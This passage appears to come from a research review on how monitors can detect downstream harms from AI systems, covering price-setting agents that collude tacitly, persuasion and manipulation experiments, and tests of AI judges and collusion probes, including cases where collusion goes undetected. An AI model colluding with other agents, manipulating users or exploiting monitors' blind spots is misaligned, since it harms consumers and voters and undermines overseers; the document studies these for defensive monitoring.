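Garra describes the results as exploratory, and seven runs are too few to measure each effect precisely. The penalty also relied on the competitive price, which Garra calculated from the demand formula but a real regulator usually doesn't know. This is reasonable for testing whether incentives work, but it leaves out the hardest part of detection, which is estimating that price. A regulator would tolerate some collusion if its estimate was too high and punish honest sellers if it was too low.

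### What simulated markets cannot show

None of these experiments tested whether a monitor could detect the harm, though they show what evidence would be available. Unlike any monitor of a real market, the researchers could detect high prices by comparing them with a benchmark they already knew, and could rerun a market from the same starting point with one thing changed.

The markets in these experiments are also very simple. Most have two sellers, fixed costs, stable demand and no new competitors, and the sellers usually see each other's prices immediately. Real shops sell thousands of products, run out of stock and face changing costs. These complications could make tacit collusion harder to sustain, but also harder to detect. A monitor that can estimate demand from nine periods of clean data might need years of data in a market where demand changes every week.

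The models may also recognise the game, since their training data includes economics textbooks. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that the models have learned collusive pricing from documents about antitrust cases or even from research papers like their own. A model that recognises a textbook market with two sellers might behave differently when it sets prices for a real shop, where the data is messier and a manager may overrule it.

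The experiments cannot show how often AI systems raise prices in practice or how much customers lose. That requires records from real markets, and Keppo and colleagues note that companies began using language models to set prices too recently to have produced much public data.

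## Experiments on AI persuasion and its later effects

Researchers who study persuasion have no benchmark like the competitive price that economists can calculate in a simulated market, because nobody can calculate what a voter ought to think about a tax. Their counterfactual is instead a randomly chosen comparison group that does not talk with the persuasive AI model. They also keep the transcripts, so they can check whether anything in a conversation predicts its later effect on the person. A monitor that reads only conversations can detect that effect only if such a sign exists.

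### Manipulative methods and harmful results

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. It uses the results to distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* lies in the method, so a model that exaggerates a danger to bypass someone's judgement has done process harm even if the person ignores it. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the person then changes their beliefs or behaviour in a way that is bad for them.

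Process harm is mostly action-level harm, since a competent reviewer can recognise it in the message, while outcome harm is downstream harm. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", so a monitor checking compliance with this rule would have to assess actual or likely harm as well as the method.

In each experiment, participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate a public policy, divide an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two invented food supplements, depending on the topic. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, while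 in the other half they suggested no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave a new rating and had a chance to act on it, for example by agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, attacks on another group, and attempts to make people doubt their usual sources of information.

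| Public policy experiments | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Participants who moved much further towards the side they already favoured | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Participants who switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Participants who agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
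| Participants who donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

When the model was instructed to manipulate, the share of its replies with cues more than tripled, but the instruction made no statistically significant difference to what participants believed or did. Talking to the model had more effect than reading the cards on every measure except donations, where the difference could be due to chance. A monitor that counted cues would have rated the version told to manipulate as far more dangerous than the other version, although the two were about equally persuasive.

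The instruction to manipulate did make a difference on some of the other topics. In the investment task, 49% of participants moved much further towards the fund they already preferred when the model was told to manipulate them, compared with 42% when it was given only the goal. In the supplement task, 55% switched sides with the instruction and 41% without it. Without the instruction, the model did slightly worse than the cards on some measures, perhaps because participants found it repetitive or because the cards looked like customer reviews. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the AI judge, so the investment and supplement results don't show whether the cues caused the difference.

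In the policy conversations, people were more likely to change their minds when the model cast doubt on their sources or attacked another group, and less likely when it appealed to fear or guilt. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so one or two may be due to chance. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

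The AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples of the cues but only 57% accurate on difficult ones, so a better judge might find a stronger link. However, people also had trouble labelling the difficult examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance, experts scored 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.05 with the non-experts whose labels served as the correct answers. A more capable model cannot do much about disagreement over what counts as a cue. Errors in borderline cases also do not easily explain why tripling the cues left the outcomes unchanged.

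Watching for manipulative cues can still be useful. Operators who object to manipulation in itself can use a weak monitor to report clear cases, whether or not the user is harmed. But the number of cues it finds does not show how much harm was done.

### Facts predict changes of opinion

The number of factual claims in a conversation is a better guide to whether it will change someone's opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Opinions moved by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told a model simply to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values or draw out their experiences worked less well than simply telling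 it to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Differences in the number of checkable claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the experiment. The amount of information may also partly explain why conversations were more persuasive than single messages. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5, a larger model, the advantage was 52%. However, a model can both present more facts and answer objections in a conversation, and this comparison does not separate the two effects.

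A later experiment limited the flow of information directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including world champions. The models were more persuasive, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held the models to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against them. But slower, shorter messages also give people more time to think of counterarguments, so the number of claims may not fully explain the result.

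A weak monitor can easily count claims. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. But the count would be nearly useless as an alarm, because a helpful answer about pensions is also full of facts. The strong relationships are also between averages over many conversations, and it is much harder to predict how one conversation affected one person.

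Transcripts contain some finer information about which replies persuade people. For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how much each person's opinion had moved. At every turn of a new conversation, this model scored at least 12 possible replies, and the persuading model sent the one with the highest score. The method increased the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 points on average, so the scores must have partly reflected how persuasive the replies were. The average gain was only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

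A monitor could use the same kind of score to detect persuasive replies rather than select them. Someone would first have to survey tens of thousands of people before and after their conversations, because the transcripts do not include their survey answers. The score would also predict only people's opinions at the end of the conversation.

### Changing minds and prompting action

A person's opinions and actions can change independently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the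 form. A comparison group talked with an AI model about something non-political.

A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The first experiment tested 15 conditions, combining five models with three kinds of conversation. The conditions that increased support for the petition most did not reliably produce the most extra signatures, which suggests that opinions were a poor guide to behaviour. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

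These correlations provide limited evidence. With only 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the range is even wider with eight strategies. All eight strategies also increased signing by similar amounts, from 16 to 24 points, which left little variation to predict. A correlation across conditions also does not show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

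Other results from the same experiments, however, also suggest that what changes people's opinions differs from what gets them to sign. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. Conditions in which people said they had learned more produced larger changes of opinion (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment) but not more signatures (−0.15). The best strategy for getting signatures let the model choose freely among several techniques, such as helping people plan when they would act or asking for a small commitment before a larger one.

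People's prior opinions may explain this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. The same message can therefore change one reader's opinion and prompt another, who already agreed, to act. A monitor that reads only the model's side of the conversation lacks information about the person's prior opinion, which helps determine the effect. The user's history might include this information, and a monitor would not need to be very capable to use it.

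This also creates a problem for monitors that watch outcome indicators. Suppose an assistant encourages one party's supporters to vote and says nothing to the other's. It could change the result of an election without changing the results of any opinion poll. A monitor that tracked only opinion would miss the harm, though it might be detectable in figures on who voted.

The petition experiments have practical limits. The researchers paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. Getting the same people to read a political argument for seven minutes at home might be harder than persuading them once they have started. Records of real conversations are more informative on this point.

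### What remains after weeks and months

Most persuasion experiments end a few minutes after the conversation, so their results are weak evidence of what people will believe at the next election. A few researchers have followed up with participants later.

| Time since the conversation | What the researchers measured | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| About two weeks | Moral judgements of 47 people | The whole shift, as far as a small sample can show |
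| One month | Political opinions after talking with GPT-4o | 36–42% of the effect |
| 5 to 10 months | Political opinions after talking with several newer models | About 14% of the effect |
| About 4.5 months | A new decision about donating to charity | No detectable effect |

The two-week result comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot discussed the act in four of the eight rounds and a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs, in the other four. In the discussions of the act, it argued for a more lenient view if the participant's rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5.

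On average, the lenient arguments lowered ratings from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later the ratings were 6.8. The strict arguments, which only 26 of the returning participants had heard, raised ratings from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation, so it is safer to say that the shift lasted. The arguments had an inconsistent effect on how much punishment people thought the offenders deserved.

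The design has a weakness, because the chatbot always argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones. Extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer again, even without any persuasion, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The neutral conversations do not by themselves rule this out. Their ratings averaged 5.4, close to the middle of the scale, so falls in the high ratings and rises in the low ones could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but a larger study that chose the direction of the arguments at random would be more convincing.

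Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one as about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people did not notice the influence, although it is hard to know what "convincing" meant for a chat about pets. A monitor with the transcripts would easily have detected the attempt to persuade, because the persuasive chatbot argued about morality and, across several conversations, always argued against the participant's first answer.

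In the political experiments, which were much larger, the effects faded substantially. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The longest follow-up was in September 2026, when the team that had compared AI models with expert persuaders asked its participants to rate the same political issues again. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 replied, usually about ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

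The 1.9-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up. Still, the follow-up shows that the models' influence on opinions was more than politeness towards the researchers, since politeness would be unlikely to last ten months.

The donation figures come from a separate experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI model gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then neither effect was detectable.

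These results are compatible because the studies measured different things after different lengths of time. Two weeks is a short time, and a sample of 47 could easily be too small to show a modest decline. The political results also suggest that the effect on opinions fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared each month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% lasted longer than that. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and participants.

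Harm can remain after the persuasion wears off. The charity kept the money that participants gave on the first day, although the conversation no longer influenced their giving months later. Similarly, if a person voted two days after a conversation and returned to her old opinion by the summer, her vote would still count. The harm from temporary persuasion therefore depends on what people can do before it wears off and how easily they can reverse those actions.

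A monitor that relies on an immediate survey will overestimate the lasting change in opinion, while one that relies on a later survey can miss an effect that has already decided an election. The effect also becomes harder to detect as it shrinks. By Lehr's rule, detecting a 1.9-point effect requires about 46 times as many people as detecting a 12.9-point one.

Researchers also can't learn much from the follow-ups about which conversations will have lasting effects, because the results are averages over many people. To predict from a transcript whether an effect will last, they would need to link the features of individual conversations to what the same people thought months later. A monitor's training data would have to include those later answers as well as the immediate ones.

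### Repeated conversations

An experiment with one conversation measures the effect of adding it to the many others a participant probably has. Someone who uses an assistant every day may encounter the same slant hundreds of times, and each exposure may come before the effects of earlier ones have faded.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Let s be the shift that each conversation causes, and let f be the fraction of the accumulated shift that survives until the next one. If the effects simply add up, the total shift approaches

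s / (1 − f).

Suppose a slanted assistant moves its users' opinions by 0.1 points a day, and 97% of the accumulated shift remains the next day. About 40% of each day's shift is then left after a month, roughly as in the 2025 study, and the total shift approaches 0.1 / 0.03, or about 3.3 points. A test of one day's use would need well over a million people per group to detect the 0.1-point shift, so even careful testing before release could miss the cause of a noticeable change in opinion.

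Adding up the effects of single conversations may overestimate or underestimate the total effect. People may stop responding once they have heard the arguments, or learn to discount an assistant that keeps returning to the same subject. They may also come to trust it more. Friends, newspapers and other assistants could strengthen the slant or counteract it. The one-off experiments cannot show which of these would happen, and Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

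*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 3,080 conversations between AI models and 770 Italian adults, who each talked to a model once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person kept the same model and the same topic throughout, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, and every conversation had ten turns. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and not to let them change the subject. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their first arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

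With these records, researchers can look for patterns that a single conversation cannot show. They could check whether a person reports less change each week, whether the model repeats its arguments, and whether something in the first transcript predicts the answers in the fourth week. A monitor could use such patterns to learn what to look for in a user's history.

But *Talk2AI* describes the dataset and does not report whether opinions changed. The cause of any change would also be hard to establish, because Carrillo and colleagues describe no comparison group that went without the AI conversations. People also judge their own changes of opinion poorly, and participants were not asked which way their opinions had changed. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data. Those who completed four long conversations and every questionnaire may have been unusually patient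 or unusually interested in talking to AI.

A stronger experiment would randomly assign people a slanted or a neutral assistant for several months, then survey both groups long after the experiment ended. Ethics limit such experiments. Akbulut and colleagues kept the possible harm in theirs small because they could not justify doing real damage to someone's health or savings. Trials can therefore measure mild influence on willing participants, but researchers still have to estimate what stronger influence would do to people who never agreed to it.

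### When accurate persuasion is harmful

Even a perfect measurement of influence would not be enough for a monitor to decide whether to raise an alarm. The models in these experiments persuaded people largely by giving them information, which assistants are also meant to do.

Checking accuracy is enough to judge some cases. In the 2025 study, about 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate, but greater persuasiveness often came with more errors. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to focus on facts and evidence. In the comparison with expert persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. A weak monitor with access to a search engine could therefore catch errors that users miss.

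But it would not stop the persuasion. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use invented information than when they told it to use real facts. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A model that never said anything false could probably still persuade many people.

Whether that is harmful depends partly on the aim. Many people would welcome an AI model that raises money for Save the Children with true statements about what donations achieve. The same technique could persuade savers to move into a high-fee fund, using only true statements about its best years. A monitor that reads a few messages may be unable to tell whether the omissions are innocent. The operator's instructions to the model would help, so they belong in the record.

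Scale also matters. One-sided campaigning is a normal part of politics because other campaigners argue for the other side. If half the country consults the same assistant and it favours one side, that balance may disappear even though each answer is one a campaigner could properly give. The companies that build the most persuasive models could also influence debates by choosing which positions those models will argue for. A monitor might need a list of refused requests, as well as the answers given to many users, to detect this.

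The definition of outcome harm does not quite fit such cases. Akbulut and colleagues count a change of belief as harmful if it goes against the person's own interests. A voter whom an assistant has persuaded to support a tax may lose nothing from it, or even gain. The objection is that one company has influenced a collective decision, which harms the electorate more than it harms any one voter.

People who do not hear an argument from an AI model may hear a worse one from somebody else. In the comparison with expert persuaders, some AI models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate. An assistant that replaces misleading leaflets could leave voters better informed and also move them towards one party. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as harm, and a longer record or a more capable monitor would not settle the question.

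Operators can avoid part of the problem by restricting what an assistant does, for example by forbidding it to argue for one side of a political question unless the user asks. A weak monitor could check this from transcripts without measuring anyone's opinion. But the rule might be too strict for a health service's assistant, which couldn't encourage vaccination if that counted as political. It would also be too lenient in some cases, because a model could still give the most persuasive case it could construct to every user who asked for arguments.

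## Experiments on monitors: what they catch when evidence is scattered

Researchers can test whether a monitor is too weak or has too little material to work with by giving weak and strong monitors the same material, then giving them all more. Most of these tests use errors in text instead of harm to a society, because it is much easier to establish whether a text contains an error.

### A stronger judge or a fuller record

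Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges looked for errors that other AI models had made, for example when answering a question from retrieved documents. Each judge read every text twice, once without its source material and once with it.

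In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer. A judge given only this reply flagged no errors in three attempts, because the reply was fluent and suitably cautious. When the same judge was also given the passages, it identified one that listed a price of $100–$300 per square foot.

| What the three judges read | Accuracy on 1,100 claims | Score for locating errors in 300 answers |
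|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 56.5–58.7% | 0.19–0.22 |
| The text and its source | 77.5–79.5% | 0.34–0.48 |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it passes. Guessing would give 50%. The other score combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged text that was wrong, and a perfect judge would get 1. On both tests, the worst judge with the source did better than the best judge without it.

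The choice of judge mattered more for locating errors when the source was available. The gap between the best and worst judge was 0.03 without the source and 0.14 with it. A source also helps only if the judge can use it. When Gemini checked summaries of long documents, having the document raised its accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. The evidence was in the document, so a stronger judge might have found it.

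Kumar and colleagues based their predictions on Ashby's work on regulators and wrote them down before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set, and most of the numerical ones failed. The finding that the source matters more than the judge is better supported, because it held on both tests in the table. But similar scores from three judges don't rule out that a much more capable model would score higher than they did without the source.

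### Choosing what to show and how to report it

Extra text can make a judge worse. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the correct source with an unrelated one of the same length, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the correct source, there were 7.5. Hiding the correct source among ten irrelevant documents did less damage, lowering the share of errors the judge found by at most 5 percentage points.

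When given only the three source sentences most relevant to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. A monitor of downstream harm may struggle to select evidence this way. A search program can look for sentences related to a claim about the cost of a second floor, but nothing in a customer's question about savings shows which of a million other conversations could reveal a bank run.

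Comparing a text with an approved example can also mislead a judge. When the judge was given a news article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences in summaries of it. When it was also given a good human-written summary, this rose to 70%, probably because it treated anything missing from that summary as an error. A monitor that compared an assistant's answers about a tax with one approved answer might mistake harmless differences for a slant. On questions with a single correct answer, however, a reference answer helped.

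Operators often act on a monitor's report, so Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when an AI model revises its work in response to one. The model's first drafts met 84% of requirements such as length or format. The share fell to 70% after the model revised using reports from a judge that had not seen the requirements. When the judge had seen them, the share rose from 84% to 88%, but it also rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without a report.

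They then compared different forms of report from the informed judge, using 300 of the responses:

| What the model received | Change in requirements met (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A score from 1 to 5 | +3.6 |
| A written explanation | +5.9 |
| A list of requirements the judge thought unmet | +1.3 |
| A correct list from a checking program | +7.4 |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | +5.9 |

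None of the judge's reports worked better than no report. The judge's list looked precise but was often wrong, naming 61% of the requirements that the drafts had already met. In a separate test, making the judge cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false alarms by 14% and hardly changed the number of errors it found. Operators could require similar citations from a monitor of markets or conversations, which would also make its alarms easier to check.

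### Requests that look harmless one at a time

In these tests, somebody had already collected the right source for each text. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of evidence that nobody has collected. In one experiment with AI agents that arrange meetings for professors and students, an adversary had several students' agents each ask about a professor's availability on one weekday, then combined the replies to reconstruct the professor's week.

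It is normal for a student to ask about Tuesday. The professor's agent disclosed its availability and named calendar events in every run, both when all the agents used GPT-5.4 and when one used Claude Opus 4.8.

Part of this harm is action-level, so a weak monitor with a rule that agents may share only free times could catch a reply that names a private appointment. But the same requests could come from students who really want meetings, and the professor's messages do not show whether somebody is combining the answers. A stronger monitor might flag the pattern as suspicious, but it would need the students' messages to confirm the suspicion.

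Chugh and colleagues propose that each agent keep a signed record of its conversations that nobody can secretly alter, so that an institution could investigate later. They have not tested whether a monitor with these records would recognise the scheme. Someone would also have to decide who may read everyone's conversations, which is a serious question when the harm being investigated is itself a loss of privacy.

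### Messages and results can disagree

Even a complete set of messages may not show whether a group has harmed anyone. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured collusion in two ways. They had an AI judge, GPT-5.4, read the agents' messages and rate the signs of collusion from 0 to 5, and they calculated who gained from the agents' decisions.

In one task, AI agents on a software team each choose a job. As in a pricing audit, an agent's regret is how much more it could have scored by choosing differently. The *coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the suspected colluders' average regret. If the others could each have scored 5 points more and the suspects only 2, the advantage is 3. The researchers can calculate the advantage exactly because they wrote the scoring rules.

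In an experiment repeated with 19 models, two agents received a private channel without any suggestion that they collude. The judge's rating rose by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain.

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the difference mainly as attempted collusion, in which agents plan to favour each other but fail. But the judge may sometimes have mistaken teamwork for collusion. In one private message they give as an example, an agent says which job it wants, asks for its partner's choice and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague might.

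The measures can also disagree in the other direction. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, while the judge's rating rose by a full point in only two. Eleven of 19 is close to what chance would produce, so this is weak evidence of what Nakamura and colleagues call hidden collusion. Their follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini is better evidence. Over 50 paired runs, the advantage rose by 2.18 points and the judge's rating by only 0.13. They chose this model because its first results were high, so the true effect is probably smaller. When they instead told the pair to maximise its own joint score, both measures rose clearly in most models.

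A monitor that looks only at total results can also miss collusion. In a simulated hospital network, the researchers told a group of agents to benefit themselves without reducing overall performance. When the group included the agent that controlled supplies, overall performance stayed close to normal, but the group usually did better than the other agents. A monitor of a real market might need to track how gains are divided, since total output could look normal while one group profits at another's expense.

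The researchers also tried a smaller judge, GPT-5.4-nano, which gave lower collusion ratings. It may have missed collusion or raised fewer false alarms, but the experiment cannot show which because nobody knew the correct rating for each conversation. The measurement method also requires the auditor to know which agents to suspect and what the team should achieve, and the tasks leave out delayed effects.

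### Honest groups that look like colluders

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built a test with a known correct answer. Committees of three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In some committees, the researchers secretly told some members to push for the worse of two options. In others, members had a private channel but used it honestly, or received the secret instruction and refused it.

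They mainly tested *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it writes). An operator can record these for models it runs itself, but not for a competitor's. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt one published detector based on activations. It flagged 88% of the colluders, but also 85% of the members who had refused, 76% of the honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary members.

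If a company had 1,000 agents that coordinate in private and ten of them were colluding, a detector with these rates would flag about nine colluders and 752 honest agents. Earlier tests missed this problem because they compared colluders only with agents that had received no secret instruction.

A probe trained on examples of honest coordination and refusal caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of the other committees, but it was mostly detecting the secret instruction. When the researchers removed that instruction from the text the model processed, the probe could barely distinguish colluders from refusers. A probe trained on members' own decisions to join or refuse relied less on the instruction but caught only 45% of attempts.

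A detector of instructions to collude would probably be of little use against Fish and colleagues' sellers, which kept prices high without being given any. Mohsin and Rahman also applied their probe to another team's recordings of agents that had colluded without instructions. The probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-counting program did well because the agents discussed the collusion in their messages.

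After the vote, AI judges that read only the committee's public discussion rated a committee with successful colluders as more suspicious than an honest one about 97% of the time. Before the vote, the figure was 67% for all attempts, successful or not, where guessing would give 50%. When the judges falsely flagged 1% of honest committees, Qwen3-14B caught 10% of attempts before the vote and Mistral-Small-24B caught 25%. Mistral-Small-24B is larger, but the models also differ in other ways, so size may not explain the gap. Most of the judges' apparent skill after the vote came from seeing the result, which is too late for a monitor that has to prevent the decision.

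In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the worse option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman trained a program on every member's stated position in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts. They call this a ceiling for monitors that read the public record, but Mistral caught 25%, so the messages must contain clues beyond those positions, such as tone or wording. Attempts without such public arguments did less damage because most of them failed.

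### Predicting how people will react

A monitor that could predict results would not have to wait for them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this kind of prediction with data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment tried 11 ways of changing people's beliefs and behaviour about climate change. Three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received a profile of each participant and predicted that person's responses.

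The models predicted individual responses almost as well as simple regressions, with average errors of about 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 for the regressions. But when Li and Ji used the predictions to estimate how much each method changed people's responses, the models were wrong by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. Nine points is roughly the entire effect of the persuasive conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. The comparison with regressions is a little unfair to the models, because the regressions were fitted to real participants' responses, which a monitor of a new product would not have.

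Errors were largest for behaviour. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with taking action. In GPT-4o-mini's predictions the correlation was 0.39, and one way of prompting the model raised it to 0.75. The predictions seem to much overestimate how consistently people act on their beliefs. There was a similar gap between opinions and actions in the petition experiments, so a monitor with the same bias could badly misjudge which conversations affect an election.

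Operators might not notice such errors. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that produced the most realistic individual responses, Claude 3 Haiku's error in estimating effects on behaviour rose from 8 points to 44. A simulated public's resemblance to the real one is therefore a poor test of whether it reacts the same way. Still, Li and Ji cite earlier studies in which models correctly predicted the direction of effects, or which effects would be largest, but exaggerated their size. That may be enough for a monitor that only has to choose which products to investigate first.

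Larger models predict people's responses better. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, found that scores rise by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters doubles. Letting a model reason for longer made no meaningful difference. Training can partly compensate for smaller size. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's responses 13% better than GPT-4o's did.

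A weak monitor with suitable training could therefore be better at this task than a more capable general model. But *SimBench* and Kolluri and colleagues scored how closely predicted responses matched real ones, and Li and Ji found that such a match is a poor guide to whether a model can predict the effect of an intervention. They did not compare small and large models, so their results don't show whether a stronger monitor would be better at foreseeing downstream harm.

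### The missing comparison

None of the studies cited here gave weak and strong monitors the same records of a downstream harm whose size the researchers already knew. Some of the data needed for such a test exists. Hackenburg and colleagues have tens of thousands of persuasive conversations with a measure of how far each person's opinion moved, and Fish and colleagues have complete pricing histories from markets where the competitive price is known.

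Researchers could ask a weak and a strong monitor to estimate the harm from a single message or price, then from the full conversation or price history, and finally with data from a comparison group or a competitive market. Comparing the two monitors at each step would show whether the weak one lacked ability, evidence or a counterfactual.

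## Observation: what price and trading records from real markets have revealed

Economists and investigators have found signs of downstream harm in ordinary market records, usually years after the conduct began. They did so without the known benchmarks and reruns that a simulated market provides.

| Conduct | Start | First public evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| German petrol stations adopt pricing software | Mid-2017 | 2020 | About 3 years |
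| American landlords adopt rent-setting software | Around 2005 | 2022 | About 17 years |
| American companies hire staff for AI pricing | 2010 or earlier | 2024 | At least 14 years |
| A trader places deceptive orders on the day of the flash crash | May 2010 | April 2015 | About 5 years |

These delays don't show how fast a dedicated monitor could have been, because for most of that time hardly anybody was looking.

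### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Germany introduced the system because regulators were worried about tacit collusion and high prices. The system has given economists an unusually complete record of prices, but it also lets a pricing program detect a rival's price cut almost immediately.

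Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices to study what happened when stations adopted pricing software. The stations had not announced when they adopted it, so the researchers looked for weeks in which a station's pricing changed abruptly, for example because it began to change prices more often or respond faster to rivals. One abrupt change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures of its pricing changed abruptly within four weeks. Most of these changes happened in mid-2017, when the software became widely available in Germany.

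Adopters may also differ from other stations. A skilled manager might both buy the software and run a more profitable station. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used an *instrumental variable*, something that influences whether a station adopts but does not otherwise affect its margin. They chose the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted the software. Head offices often help their stations pay for new technology, and one local manager's skill should not affect whether they do.

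The estimates changed as the researchers revised their methods:

| Version of the study | Stations counted as adopters | Rise in adopters' average margin | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 9% | 28% |
| 2021 | About 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Final version | About 20% | 15% | Almost 40% |

Assad and colleagues defined small markets as those with two stations in the first two versions, and two or three in the final version, published in 2024.

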